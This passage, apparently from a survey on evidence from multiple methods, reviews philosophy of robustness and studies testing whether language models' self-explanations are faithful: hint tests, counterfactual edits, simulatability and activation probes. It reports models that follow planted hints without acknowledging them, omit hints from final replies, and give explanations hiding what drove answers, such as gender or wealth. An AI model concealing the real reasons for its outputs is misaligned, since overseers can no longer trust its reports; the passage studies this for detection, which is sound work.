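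Reliability independence also depends on the claim under test. Kuorikoski and Marchionni compare two brain-scanning methods: functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks the tiny currents neurons produce when they communicate. If the claim is that a certain area of the brain is active, the two methods are fairly independent, because a fault in measuring blood oxygen has little to do with a fault in measuring currents. To support the claim that the person is afraid, however, both methods need the hypothesis that activity in this area goes with fear. If that hypothesis is wrong, both scans will mislead the researchers in the same way, however accurately they locate the activity.

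Researchers have to judge whether two methods are independent separately for each claim they test. For example, a probe and an ablation might be fairly independent as evidence that a direction in a model's activations affects the model's answer, but much less independent as evidence that the direction represents a colleague's opinion.

Stegenga had earlier asked that different methods' problematic assumptions be independent of one another, and worried that nobody has a general way to identify those assumptions. Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that scientists don't need a general way, because reliability independence comes in degrees and they can learn about it by experiment. They can try both methods on a phenomenon they already understand, or change something that affects the phenomenon and see whether both methods' readings change too. Neuroscientists doubted fMRI for a long time because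 they did not fully understand the physics of its signal. They were eventually persuaded by an experiment in which researchers stimulated a macaque's brain directly with electricity and found that the fMRI images reliably reflected the stimulation.

This experiment is a good reason to trust fMRI, but testing methods one at a time cannot show that their errors are unrelated. To show that, researchers need to apply both methods to cases where they know the truth and check whether the methods fail on the same ones.

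### The cost of a shared artefact

The constructed example of three methods shows how much such shared failures can matter. Each method gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if the hint produced the answer and 0.2 if it did not. The prior probability that the hint produced the answer is 0.3.

Now suppose that some quirk in the wording of the question occasionally makes all three methods positive, whether or not the hint mattered. Call the probability of this artefact *a*, and suppose that the methods are conditionally independent whenever it is absent. To keep the comparison fair, each method must have the same overall error rates as before. Without the artefact, its false-positive rate *f* must therefore be a little lower than 0.2, and its true-positive rate *t* a little lower than 0.8:

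*a* + (1 − *a*) × *f* = 0.2

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *t* = 0.8

If *a* is 0.05, *f* is about 0.158 and *t* about 0.789. All three methods can be positive either because the artefact is present or because each gives a positive result without it:

P(all three positive | not-*H*) = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *f*³ ≈ 0.054

P(all three positive | *H*) = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *t*³ ≈ 0.517

The joint likelihood ratio is the second figure divided by the first, or about 9.6. The same calculation for other values of *a* gives:

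| Probability of the artefact | False claims, out of 1,000, that all three methods support | Joint likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim after three positive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 64 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 17 | 30 | 0.93 |
| 0.05 | 54 | 9.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.15 | 150 | 3.5 | 0.60 |

An artefact that occurs in 1% of cases halves the likelihood ratio. If it occurs in 15% of cases, three positive results support the claim less than a single positive result, which has a ratio of 4 and raises the claim's probability to 0.63.

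An extra positive result can weaken the evidence for a claim. With *a* at 0.15, the first two positive results have a joint ratio of about 4.2, slightly better than one alone, but a third lowers it to 3.5. The ratio falls because, after two positive results, a third is more likely if the claim is false than if it is true. If the claim is false, the first two results almost certainly come from the artefact, so the third method has a probability of about 0.98 of being positive too. If the claim is true, the first two results probably have nothing to do with the artefact, and the third method may still miss the effect, so its probability of being positive is only about 0.82.

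A researcher who validated the methods separately would see none of this, because each method has a 20% false-positive rate in every row of the table and only the overlap between their errors changes.

### Whether more varied evidence always supports a claim more

Philosophers call the general principle at stake the variety-of-evidence thesis. According to this thesis, more varied evidence for a hypothesis supports it more strongly, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a probabilistic model in which the thesis sometimes fails, although it sounds like common sense and some philosophers thought they had already proved it.

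*The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes, 2020) describes a simplified model in which a source of evidence is either reliable and always gives the right result, or unreliable and gives random results unrelated to the hypothesis. The question is whether two positive results support the hypothesis more if they come from two independent sources or from one source used twice.

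Suppose that a source has a 0.2 probability of being reliable, and that an unreliable source gives a positive result 20% of the time. For one source used twice, the likelihood ratio is

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2²) / (0.8 × 0.2²) = 7.25

For two sources used once each, it is

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2)² / (0.8 × 0.2)² ≈ 5.06

The single source does better because an unreliable source would seldom give two positive results in a row. A second positive result is therefore a sign that the source is reliable, which makes both results more credible. With two separate sources, the second result is much weaker evidence that the first source is reliable. In this model, a single source does better whenever an unknown source is more likely than not to be unreliable and to give a negative result on a given occasion. Here that probability is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

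Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, objected to the idea that unreliable sources behave randomly. He modelled an unreliable source as systematically biased, so that it either always gives a positive result or always gives a negative one. Repeating a measurement with the same source then adds nothing, because the second result is bound to match the first. If 20% of unreliable sources are of the always-positive kind, the numbers become:

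| | Unreliable sources are random | Unreliable sources are biased |
|---|---|---|
| Two positive results from one source | 7.25 | 2.25 |
| One positive result from each of two sources | 5.06 | 5.06 |

When sources are biased, two independent ones always give stronger evidence than one. The right model depends on how a method fails. A noisy instrument may be close to Bovens and Hartmann's random source, while the probe that always responds to the word "Saturn" is biased in Claveau's sense.

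Claveau found another problem for the thesis when he allowed sources to be partly independent. More independence sometimes meant less support, although only when the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable. He suggested that the thesis might assume reasonably trustworthy sources. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier showed that this assumption was not enough to make the thesis hold when they considered a second kind of variety. Evidence can be varied because it comes from different sources or because it concerns different consequences of the hypothesis.

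A medical example makes their numbers easier to follow. A patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. Each of two symptoms occurs in 33% of people with the disease and 1% of people without it. Apart from the disease, nothing connects the symptoms. One laboratory tests for both, and it has a 75% chance of being reliable. If it is unreliable, it always reports the same result, which has a 33% chance of being positive.

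A positive test for the first symptom raises the probability of the disease from 50% to 79%. If the laboratory tests for the same symptom again, the result must be the same, so the probability stays at 79%. If it tests for the other symptom and the result is also positive, the evidence is more varied, but the probability of the disease falls to 67%. This is because even patients with the disease rarely have both symptoms, so it is now more likely that the laboratory reports everything as positive. The probability of that rises from 39% after the first result to 67% after the second. The third positive result in the artefact example lowered the probability of the hypothesis for the same reason.

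Using separate laboratories does not always remove the problem. Claveau and Grenier give another case in which two fully independent sources raise the probability of a hypothesis to 85% if both test the same consequence, but only to 79% if they test different ones. The second result still helps when the consequences differ, but less than a check of the first source's finding would have.

These failures occur only under some conditions. In their model, replacing one shared source with two fully independent ones always increases support if the choice of consequences stays the same. Testing one consequence twice could give more support than testing two unrelated ones only if each consequence was better at ruling a hypothesis in than at ruling it out, as the symptoms are in the medical story. They conclude that the thesis is a rule of thumb with exceptions. In the worst version they examined,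 the thesis holds for about three times as many combinations of numbers as it fails for. This ratio is not a probability, since nobody knows how often each combination occurs in practice.

Landes disputes part of this result. The formula Claveau used for partial independence, which Claveau and Grenier adopted, sometimes yields negative probabilities, which are impossible. Landes proposes a simpler measure that varies linearly from full dependence to full independence. Two sources halfway between these extremes can be treated as having an even chance of being really one source or being fully independent. On this measure, partial independence creates no new failures. If two independent sources do better than one, every step towards independence helps.

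Landes acknowledges that the objection does not refute the older counterexamples. These include Bovens and Hartmann's random sources and a later model by Osimani and Landes, in which even reliable sources make mistakes and unreliable ones lean towards positive results. The objection also does not affect the medical example, which compares one symptom with two unrelated ones and never uses the disputed formula. Landes's result covers only two pieces of evidence and one way of measuring independence.

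The thesis is not universally true, but the reasons it fails are useful. Variety can do harm when agreement is more likely if a source is biased than if the hypothesis is true. A researcher who adds a method should therefore ask what else could have produced the results so far, and whether the new method would be less affected by it.

### Eliminating a rival explanation

This question is central to Schupbach's alternative account. *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* holds that no definition based on probabilistic independence captures the kind of diversity that matters.

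Kuorikoski and Marchionni report his argument about the grains of pollen moving in liquid. Suppose a vital force or the liquid causes the motion, rather than collisions with molecules. Once scientists have seen one kind of pollen move, they have more reason to expect the next kind to move too. The results are therefore related even if the molecular hypothesis is false, so conditional probabilistic independence fails. Yet testing several kinds of pollen was still sensible. The same problem can arise for almost any claim, because a claim can be false in many ways, some of which will affect several methods.

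Stegenga and Menon agree that probabilistic independence cannot explain why agreement between methods should be as strong evidence as many philosophers believe, but maintain that it correctly describes one form of independent evidence. Kuorikoski and Marchionni think the problem is less severe in practice, because only causes that could plausibly imitate the phenomenon need to be unrelated.

Building on the philosopher Paul Horwich's work, Schupbach proposes that a new method adds diversity if it can rule out a rival explanation of why the earlier results agree. In the case of Brownian motion, testing a second kind of pollen can rule out causes peculiar to the first, and testing a grain of inorganic dust could also rule out a vital force. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach claims that this kind of explanatory account is truer to how scientists work.

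The artefact example shows why the choice of a new method matters. With the artefact at 0.15, three positive results left the joint likelihood ratio at 3.5 and the probability of the claim at 0.60. Suppose the researcher can add one of two further methods, each with the same error rates as the others. The first is also subject to the artefact, and a positive result from it lowers the ratio to 2.9 and the probability to 0.56. Only the second can distinguish the claim from its main rival explanation, because it is immune to the artefact. Its errors are also unrelated to those of the other methods, and a positive result from it raises the ratio to 14 and the probability to 0.86.

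A researcher may be able to test a rival explanation without a new method. Suppose that in the planet case, deleting the hint changes the answer and a probe appears to find the colleague's opinion in the activations. Both results might depend on the word "Saturn" in the hint, not on the recommendation. The researcher could replace the hint with "A colleague who teaches astronomy owns a poster of Saturn" and repeat both tests. If the model now answers Jupiter and the probe no longer detects a recommendation, that explanation becomes much less credible. Repeating the same methods adds no ontic independence, but it gives better evidence here than adding a third method that also responded to the word.

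Although Avery's six tests all used the same sample, one of them gave stronger evidence against the main rival explanation than several of the others together. The rival explanation was that a trace of protein caused the transformation. A sample that was mostly DNA would have had roughly the composition, ultraviolet absorption and molecular weight of DNA whether or not this was true. But if the active ingredient was a protein, it is harder to explain why an enzyme that breaks down DNA inactivated it, unless the protein depended on the DNA around it or the enzyme also damaged protein.

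Schupbach's approach has been less secure for agreement between theoretical models, a limit Harris (2025) examines in *Robustness Reexamined*. For measurements and experiments, the main difficulty is that researchers can only test rival explanations they have thought of. Biologists who did not suspect their fixation technique had no reason to design an experiment to rule it out. Kuorikoski and Marchionni therefore regard elimination and triangulation as different strategies that work together. Using methods that differ in as many respects as possible offers some protection against errors nobody has imagined. When results stop agreeing, however, researchers can more easily tell where the error came from if they have changed only one thing at a time.

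## Behavioural tests of self-explanations

Researchers can test a self-explanation behaviourally by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies. They can add a cause that the explanation should mention, alter a factor that it names, or ask related questions whose answers it should help to predict. If the model reports a state, they can change the surrounding wording while keeping the model's situation the same. These tests don't require access to activations, so researchers can use them on commercial models that outsiders can only query.

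### Adding a cue

The planet case is an informal version of a test from 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues biased prompts towards particular answers, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by making the answers to worked examples follow a positional pattern. The models followed these biases without mentioning them in their chains of thought.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Reasoning models may still be an improvement, since Chua and Evans,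 in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), found that they mention cues significantly more often than other models, even after allowing for false positives.

Young's own study followed Chen and colleagues' design with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that favours a randomly chosen wrong option.
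3. Keep the case only if the model switches to that option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of cases kept at step 3 that pass step 4. With 498 questions and five kinds of written hint, the models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of these cases. The figure ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models and had little to do with their size. It also depended on the hint:

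| What the hint claimed about the wrong option | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone found it by unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the score Chen and colleagues reported. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that the judge applied a broader criterion. If so, such scores depend on the test as well as the model.

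In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young shows how much the criterion matters. A search for telltale phrases found acknowledgements in 74.4% of the same 10,276 cases. When a panel of three language models also judged the cases the search missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. For the professor hint, the search and panel together found acknowledgements in 97.3% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 found them in 53.9%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by the other.

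The methods disagree because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. Suppose the model in the planet case writes, "The colleague favours Saturn, but let me check. Saturn spins fastest, so (B)." A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement. A judge who asks whether the reasoning depends on the hint should not count it. The stricter verdict seems right, because the text implies that the model would have chosen Saturn anyway.

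Input and output alone can't show whether an omitted cue still shaped the explanation. The nearest behavioural evidence is Young's comparison of the chain of thought with the final reply. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young's interpretation that models systematically suppress mentions of the hint seems too strong, since the prompt asked the models to select an answer, and a short reply need not list every influence. But the comparison shows that a model can leave out of its reply a cue it has just written about in its chain of thought.

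Step 3 has a weakness too. Young asked each question once without a hint and once with each hint, at the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable. A model that is nearly evenly split between two options may still change its answer by chance. If it then gives its real reasons without mentioning the hint, the test counts a true explanation as unfaithful. Asking each question many times without a hint would show how often the answer changes by chance.

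The hints in this design are also always wrong, which may affect how often models mention them. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that cue tests will stop working as models improve, because the tests cannot assess a model that ignores the cue. The models in Young's study still switched to the hinted option in between 20% and 45% of hinted runs on average, though some of the hints were obvious. A more lasting limitation is that a cue test checks only whether the explanation omits the cue and does not test the reasons the explanation gives.

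### Editing the factors an explanation names

If the model's explanation gives Saturn's fast rotation as the reason for choosing it, a researcher can add "Assume that Saturn takes 30 hours to rotate" to the question. If the model still answers (B), the stated reason was not necessary for its answer.

Madsen and colleagues used their résumé test, in which the model itself proposes the edit, on film reviews and three other reading tasks. They also asked models to list or black out the words needed to classify a text, then checked whether the models could still classify it without those words. The results varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation. The largest Llama 2 model could reliably edit a film review to change its own verdict, but it could not do the same on the other tasks. It did well at naming the essential words on two of those other tasks but poorly on the reviews.

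Madsen and colleagues consider a failure less informative than a pass, since a different prompt might have produced a faithful explanation. A pass can also be uninformative, because a model could pass by blacking out the entire text, although the researchers did not see any model do this.

These checks cover only the factors that the model's explanation names. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, also edited factors that the explanation left out. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. Its explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, the model chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time.

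To do this systematically, Matton and colleagues had a second language model list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept removed or altered. They collected 50 responses to each version. For each concept they then estimated two quantities:

- its causal effect, which is how far changing the concept shifts the model's answers;
- its explanation-implied effect, which is how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered.

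For a concept *C* in a question *x*, the causal effect is

CE(*x*, *C*) = average over *c*′ of *D*(P(answer | *x* with *C* changed to *c*′) ‖ P(answer | *x*))

Here *c*′ is each alternative value of the concept, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they differ more. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two effects across its concepts. A high score means that the explanations cite influential concepts more often than unimportant ones.

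One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man was asking for help with measurements while the rich man checked the oven. It then asked who was "generally incompetent", with "undetermined" as an option. GPT-4o's results were:

| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
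| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| How wealthy they were | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o scored −0.34, because its explanations always cited something that hardly mattered and never mentioned what mattered most.

Matton and colleagues needed two different edits to find both hidden influences on the models' answers to this question. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 almost always answered "undetermined" to the original question and cited its ambiguity. When the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, both models often chose the man who asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. The researchers infer that safety training makes the models cautious when a question mentions social identity. Swapping the men's wealth revealed a bias. Both models were more likely to call the man who asked for help incompetent when he was rich.

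Over 30 questions from this social-bias task, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, the models scored, in the same order, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The uncertainty is too large to rank them with confidence (for GPT-3.5 on the first task, the 90% interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00). The individual cases are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, at 0.32, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it and always cited her vital signs, whose effect was 0.07.

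A correlation can also mislead when nothing in the question has much effect. All three concepts in the bake-sale question had an effect of 0.03 on Claude's answers, so there was almost no variation to compare with its explanations. The resulting score of 0.45 has an interval from −0.18 to 1.00. Unless researchers have trained a known preference into the model, they can also only estimate what drove an answer, and a badly written edit distorts the estimate they use to judge the explanation.

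### Predicting answers to related questions

Mayne and colleagues start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Researchers call this property simulatability. To test it, they show a second model, the predictor, a question, the first model's answer and a related question. The predictor guesses how the first model will answer the related question, once without the explanation and once with it. The normalised gain is

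gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of every 20 errors, a gain of 30%. The comparison matters because a predictor may do well without any explanation.

The predictor must predict the model's actual answer, even if that answer is wrong. For this reason, *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reproduces a prompt that tells the predictor not to assume the model will answer correctly. The related question must also be close to the original. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model that judges a hummingbird heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. Predicting whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill requires knowing what it believes a dollar bill weighs, which its explanation could not reveal.

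The questions came from real datasets, mostly records such as those of heart patients, and the paired cases differed in at most two features. Across 7,000 pairs and 18 models, explanations helped every model on average, with gains between 11% and 36.5%. The average gain was 43% on diabetes records but only 6% on moral dilemmas about a self-driving car.

Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the genders.

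Gain can be low even when the explanations are true, because nobody can fully predict a model that answers the same question differently on different occasions. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest gain possible for two such models. Explanations from Qwen3-32B produced a gain of 35.6%, while a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached 77.8%. For gemma-3-27B-it, the figures were 34.9% and 91.0%. Inconsistency therefore accounts for less than half of each model's shortfall from 100%.

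A high gain has its own ambiguity, because a sensible justification might help the predictor whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
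| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations did better than borrowed ones in every family, which the researchers attribute to privileged self-knowledge. But the borrowed explanations, written without access to the model being explained, produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Even the remaining tenth may not require a model to observe its own reasoning. A model that tends to rely on age when it assesses patients may also tend to mention age when it justifies an assessment, simply because the same weights produce both.

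People seem to benefit less than predictor models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant saw an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth use this case to show how a persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

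The choice of related questions mattered here too. Explanations improved people's accuracy by six points when the new question spelled out relevant facts, but lowered it by two when GPT-3.5 had written the new question. When language models made the predictions, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15. The stronger model gained less partly because it predicted better without explanations. Simulatability therefore depends on the reader and the questions as well as on the explanation.

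### Changing only what a report is expected to say

A report such as "I'm frustrated" doesn't name a factor that a researcher could edit. Szeider (2026) proposes in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* that a faithful report of this kind should stay the same if the wording around the model changes but its situation does not.

Szeider gave four models an impossible task. They had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason, and they had to rate their distress from 1 to 7 with each action. In half of the main runs, they could also use a "reset" tool that only returned a message. In the tool's description, Szeider said it would return the model to a neutral state and recommended it for "elevated processing strain". In the other half, they had a neutral tool that reported the system was working normally.

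Models' distress ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points immediately after they used the reset tool. After the neutral tool, the fall ranged from zero to 0.57, depending on the model. The description mattered more than the message. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the message neutral, ratings still fell by 1.29. In another set of runs, he told the models to ignore such language and report only on their progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still gave lower ratings after using the tool, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using it.

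The models chose when to use each tool, and the reset tool was described as something to use when strain was high. Ratings tend to fall after a peak anyway, so a drop after a reset may not be due to the tool. Comparing it with the neutral tool does not fully solve this problem, because the neutral tool was not described that way. Comparing whole sessions is more convincing, since the models did not choose which tool they had. Ratings were lower overall and rose less during the session when the reset tool was available. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings averaged 3.01 with the reset tool and 3.65 with the neutral one.

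Szeider gives two interpretations. The models may have written whatever suited a story about relief, in which case the reports were false. Or the description may have changed something inside the models, as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain, in which case the reports may have been true. The second is plausible because Martorell and Bianchi found that merely asking about a state shifted their internal readings of it. In either case, as Szeider concludes, the ratings are poor evidence about how the task is going. It is still open whether they are also poor evidence about the model's own state, which the models were asked to rate on a scale from "at ease" to "maximum distress".

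### Consistency without faithfulness

All these tests compare a model's outputs with each other. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that such tests measure self-consistency, and that a model can be consistent without being faithful. It describes a model that passed because its outputs agreed, although it used quite different processes to answer and to explain. Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. This comes closer to examining the process, but as Mayne and colleagues point out, it assumes that the patterns will match if the explanation is faithful.

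A false explanation can still predict a model's answers, as Claude's did when it claimed to have carried the 1 in adding 36 and 59. If someone changes 59 to 58, the schoolbook method gives 94, and so will the model if it adds correctly. A reader who believed the explanation would predict every correct sum. The normalised gain would be close to zero, but only because a reader who can add could make the same predictions without the explanation.

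Madsen and colleagues acknowledge a more general version of this possibility. A model that imitates people well enough, both when it answers and when it says what would change its answer, could pass their checks with no knowledge of its own workings. Each test also has errors of its own:

| Test | A false self-explanation can pass if | A true self-explanation can fail if |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a cue | it admits the cue's influence but adds a reason that played no part | the answer changed by chance and the cue had no influence |
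| Editing a named factor | the edit also changes the real cause | another factor was enough to keep the answer the same |
| Predicting related answers | it suggests a rule that happens to fit the model's behaviour | the model answers inconsistently or the reader misapplies the explanation |
| Changing the expected report | the model gives the same report whatever its state | the new wording changes the state itself |

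The second row covers a common situation. Suppose a model rejects an applicant who has a biology degree and no programming experience, and explains that the degree counted against them. If the lack of experience was enough for a rejection, changing the degree will not change the answer, even if the degree also influenced the decision. Editing both factors, separately and together, would reveal the degree's influence. Researchers can likewise repeat questions to measure how much the answers vary by chance, or try several kinds of edit. But testing Claude on more sums would not expose its false account of addition, because the schoolbook method it described gives the same answers as the method it used.

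## What probes show about self-explanations

More sums could not expose Claude's false account of addition, but Anthropic's researchers found the mismatch by examining the model's internal activity. A probe is one of the simplest tools for doing this. To check a self-explanation with one, a researcher:

1. collects examples with and without some property;
2. fits a small predictor to the activations that those examples produce;
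3. tests the predictor on new examples;
4. applies it to the case in question and compares its reading with what the model says.

In the planet case, the examples could be quiz questions with and without a colleague's recommendation. The probe might then detect a recommendation when the model answers (B), even though the model's explanation mentions only Saturn's rotation. But passing step 3 shows only that the probe can distinguish the two kinds of example. The researcher still doesn't know which difference between them the probe detects, or whether the model's answer depended on that difference.

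### Four states over forty conversations

*Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) used probes to check numeric self-reports of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. The main model tested was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. It held 40 ten-turn conversations with a second language model, which played a user asking about everyday topics such as meal planning or a noisy neighbour. After each turn, the researchers asked Llama to rate one of its states from 0 to 9. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the copy didn't include Llama's earlier ratings.

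As in *Don't Ask*, each probe was a difference between average activations. Here the activations came from answers to 20 to 24 neutral questions under opposing instructions, such as to be a bored or an interested assistant. The researchers chose the layer where the probe best separated 40 new first-person sentences, half for each side of the contrast, and averaged the probe's score over that layer and its four nearest neighbours. The sentences came from a different source than the training answers, so the probes are less likely to have learned only the model's style. But using the same sentences to choose the layer probably makes the probes look slightly better than they are.

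The ratings the model printed were nearly useless. For focus and impulsivity, it gave the same digit in all 40 conversations at most turns. Martorell and Bianchi therefore calculated an average rating from the probability *P*(*i*) that the model assigned to each digit *i*:

rating = 0 × *P*(0) + 1 × *P*(1) + … + 9 × *P*(9)

If the model gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, it prints 7, but the average rating weighted by probability is 7.4. A user who sees only the printed digit can't see this difference.

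The researchers compared these ratings with the probe's score for the model's previous reply. Each of the four ratings rose with its matching score. When random directions replaced the probes, the correlations were only between −0.11 and 0.17. Three of the four states showed a clear correlation at the first turn, so the result doesn't depend on ratings and scores drifting together over the conversation.

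A pleasant conversation could still raise the probe's score and, separately, lead the model to give a high rating. Martorell and Bianchi's steering step addresses this possibility by adding each direction to the activations at five strengths, from −4 to +4, without changing the conversation's text. The matching rating rose steadily as the strength increased in all four cases.

| State | Separation of test sentences | Correlation of rating with probe score | Variation in ratings explained | Rise in rating from strength −4 to +4 |
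|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 3.34 | 0.68 | 48% | about 1.5 points |
| Interest | 1.67 | 0.76 | 54% | about 2.0 points |
| Focus | 1.99 | 0.40 | 12% | about 3.2 points |
| Impulsivity | 3.60 | 0.51 | 31% | about 0.5 points |

The separation is the gap between the average scores of the two groups of sentences, divided by the typical spread within a group. The last column is calculated from the fitted slopes.

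Steering shows that the ratings depend on the activations along these directions and not only on the words of the conversation, but it doesn't show what the directions represent. The instructions for the wellbeing probe asked mostly for a happy or sad tone, so its direction may represent a cheerful manner, and a model steered towards that manner would naturally rate itself as happy. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that a probe may mix emotion with persona or style, but argue that the model would still be introspecting on whatever the direction represents. Even so, the ratings would reveal less about whether the model is happy than the label "wellbeing" suggests.

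The table also shows that a probe's success on test sentences is a poor guide to how it relates to the model's reports. The impulsivity probe separated the sentences best, but steering along its direction changed the ratings least. The focus probe had the weakest correlation with the ratings, perhaps because the model's focus varied little in ordinary conversation, but steering along its direction changed them most.

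### Whether each rating tracks its own probe

Random directions are a weak control, because ratings and probes that all responded to the general tone of the conversation would still pass it. Discriminant validity requires each rating to track its own probe more closely than it tracks the other three probes.

Martorell and Bianchi do not report that comparison. They steered along one state while measuring another, but did so to test whether the second state's ratings would match its own probe more closely. When they steered towards focus, the wellbeing probe explained 30% of the variation in wellbeing ratings at the lowest strength and 76% at the highest. This was the only one of 12 such combinations in which the effect survived correction for multiple tests.

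These runs also give some reason to doubt that the four measures are separate. Steering towards focus also changed the average wellbeing rating, although the two directions barely overlap. The impulsivity and interest directions overlap much more, with an average cosine similarity of 0.43 in absolute value, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same line). Impulsivity ratings fell during the conversations while the other three rose, but this doesn't establish that the model distinguishes the states, because a model that described itself in increasingly favourable terms would produce the same pattern.

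Results from other models were mixed. In the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlations were 0.93 for wellbeing, 0.96 for interest and −0.23 for focus, while impulsivity showed no clear correlation. Wellbeing was the only state tested outside the Llama family, and its correlation was 0.49 in a Qwen model and 0.28 in a Gemma model.

Steering moved the ratings the wrong way for focus in the smallest Llama model and for impulsivity in the largest. Martorell and Bianchi took this as a sign that the probe might be poor, and left both cases out when they averaged the variation explained at each model size. Their averages rise from 12% to 37% to 61% as the models get larger. Including the two cases would make them about 9%, 37% and 46%. The averages still rise with model size, but Martorell and Bianchi used the model's reports to help decide which probes were valid, so the higher averages are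 not independent evidence that the reports are accurate.

### What an accurate probe may have learned

A probe can be accurate just because the property is obvious from the prompt. Eftekharizadeh notes that a cue is easy to decode early in the network simply because its words are in the text. A probe for the colleague's recommendation could therefore be perfectly accurate even if the recommendation never affected the model's output.

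Researchers can check for this by training a second probe on the words alone. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) ran this check on a probe that predicted whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. Probes trained on the prompt's tokens, or on random numbers, did little better than chance, so the original probe's accuracy depended on something the model had computed. The check can't show the same for the recommendation probe, because the recommendation is visible in the prompt.

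A probe may also predict the model's answer rather than the reasoning behind it. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to distinguish a model's correct predictions from its errors. The models got almost every contradiction wrong and did well when one statement followed from another, so a probe could succeed by detecting which answer the model was about to give. Similarly, if the colleague always recommends (B) in the training examples, a probe meant to detect whether the model is following the colleague may detect only whether it is about to answer (B).

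Another danger is that the probe learns the task itself from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), proposed a test for this using parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. "Walk" might always count as a noun and "table" always as a verb. A model has no reason to represent these arbitrary labels, so if a probe predicts them well, it has presumably memorised them. Hewitt and Liang defined

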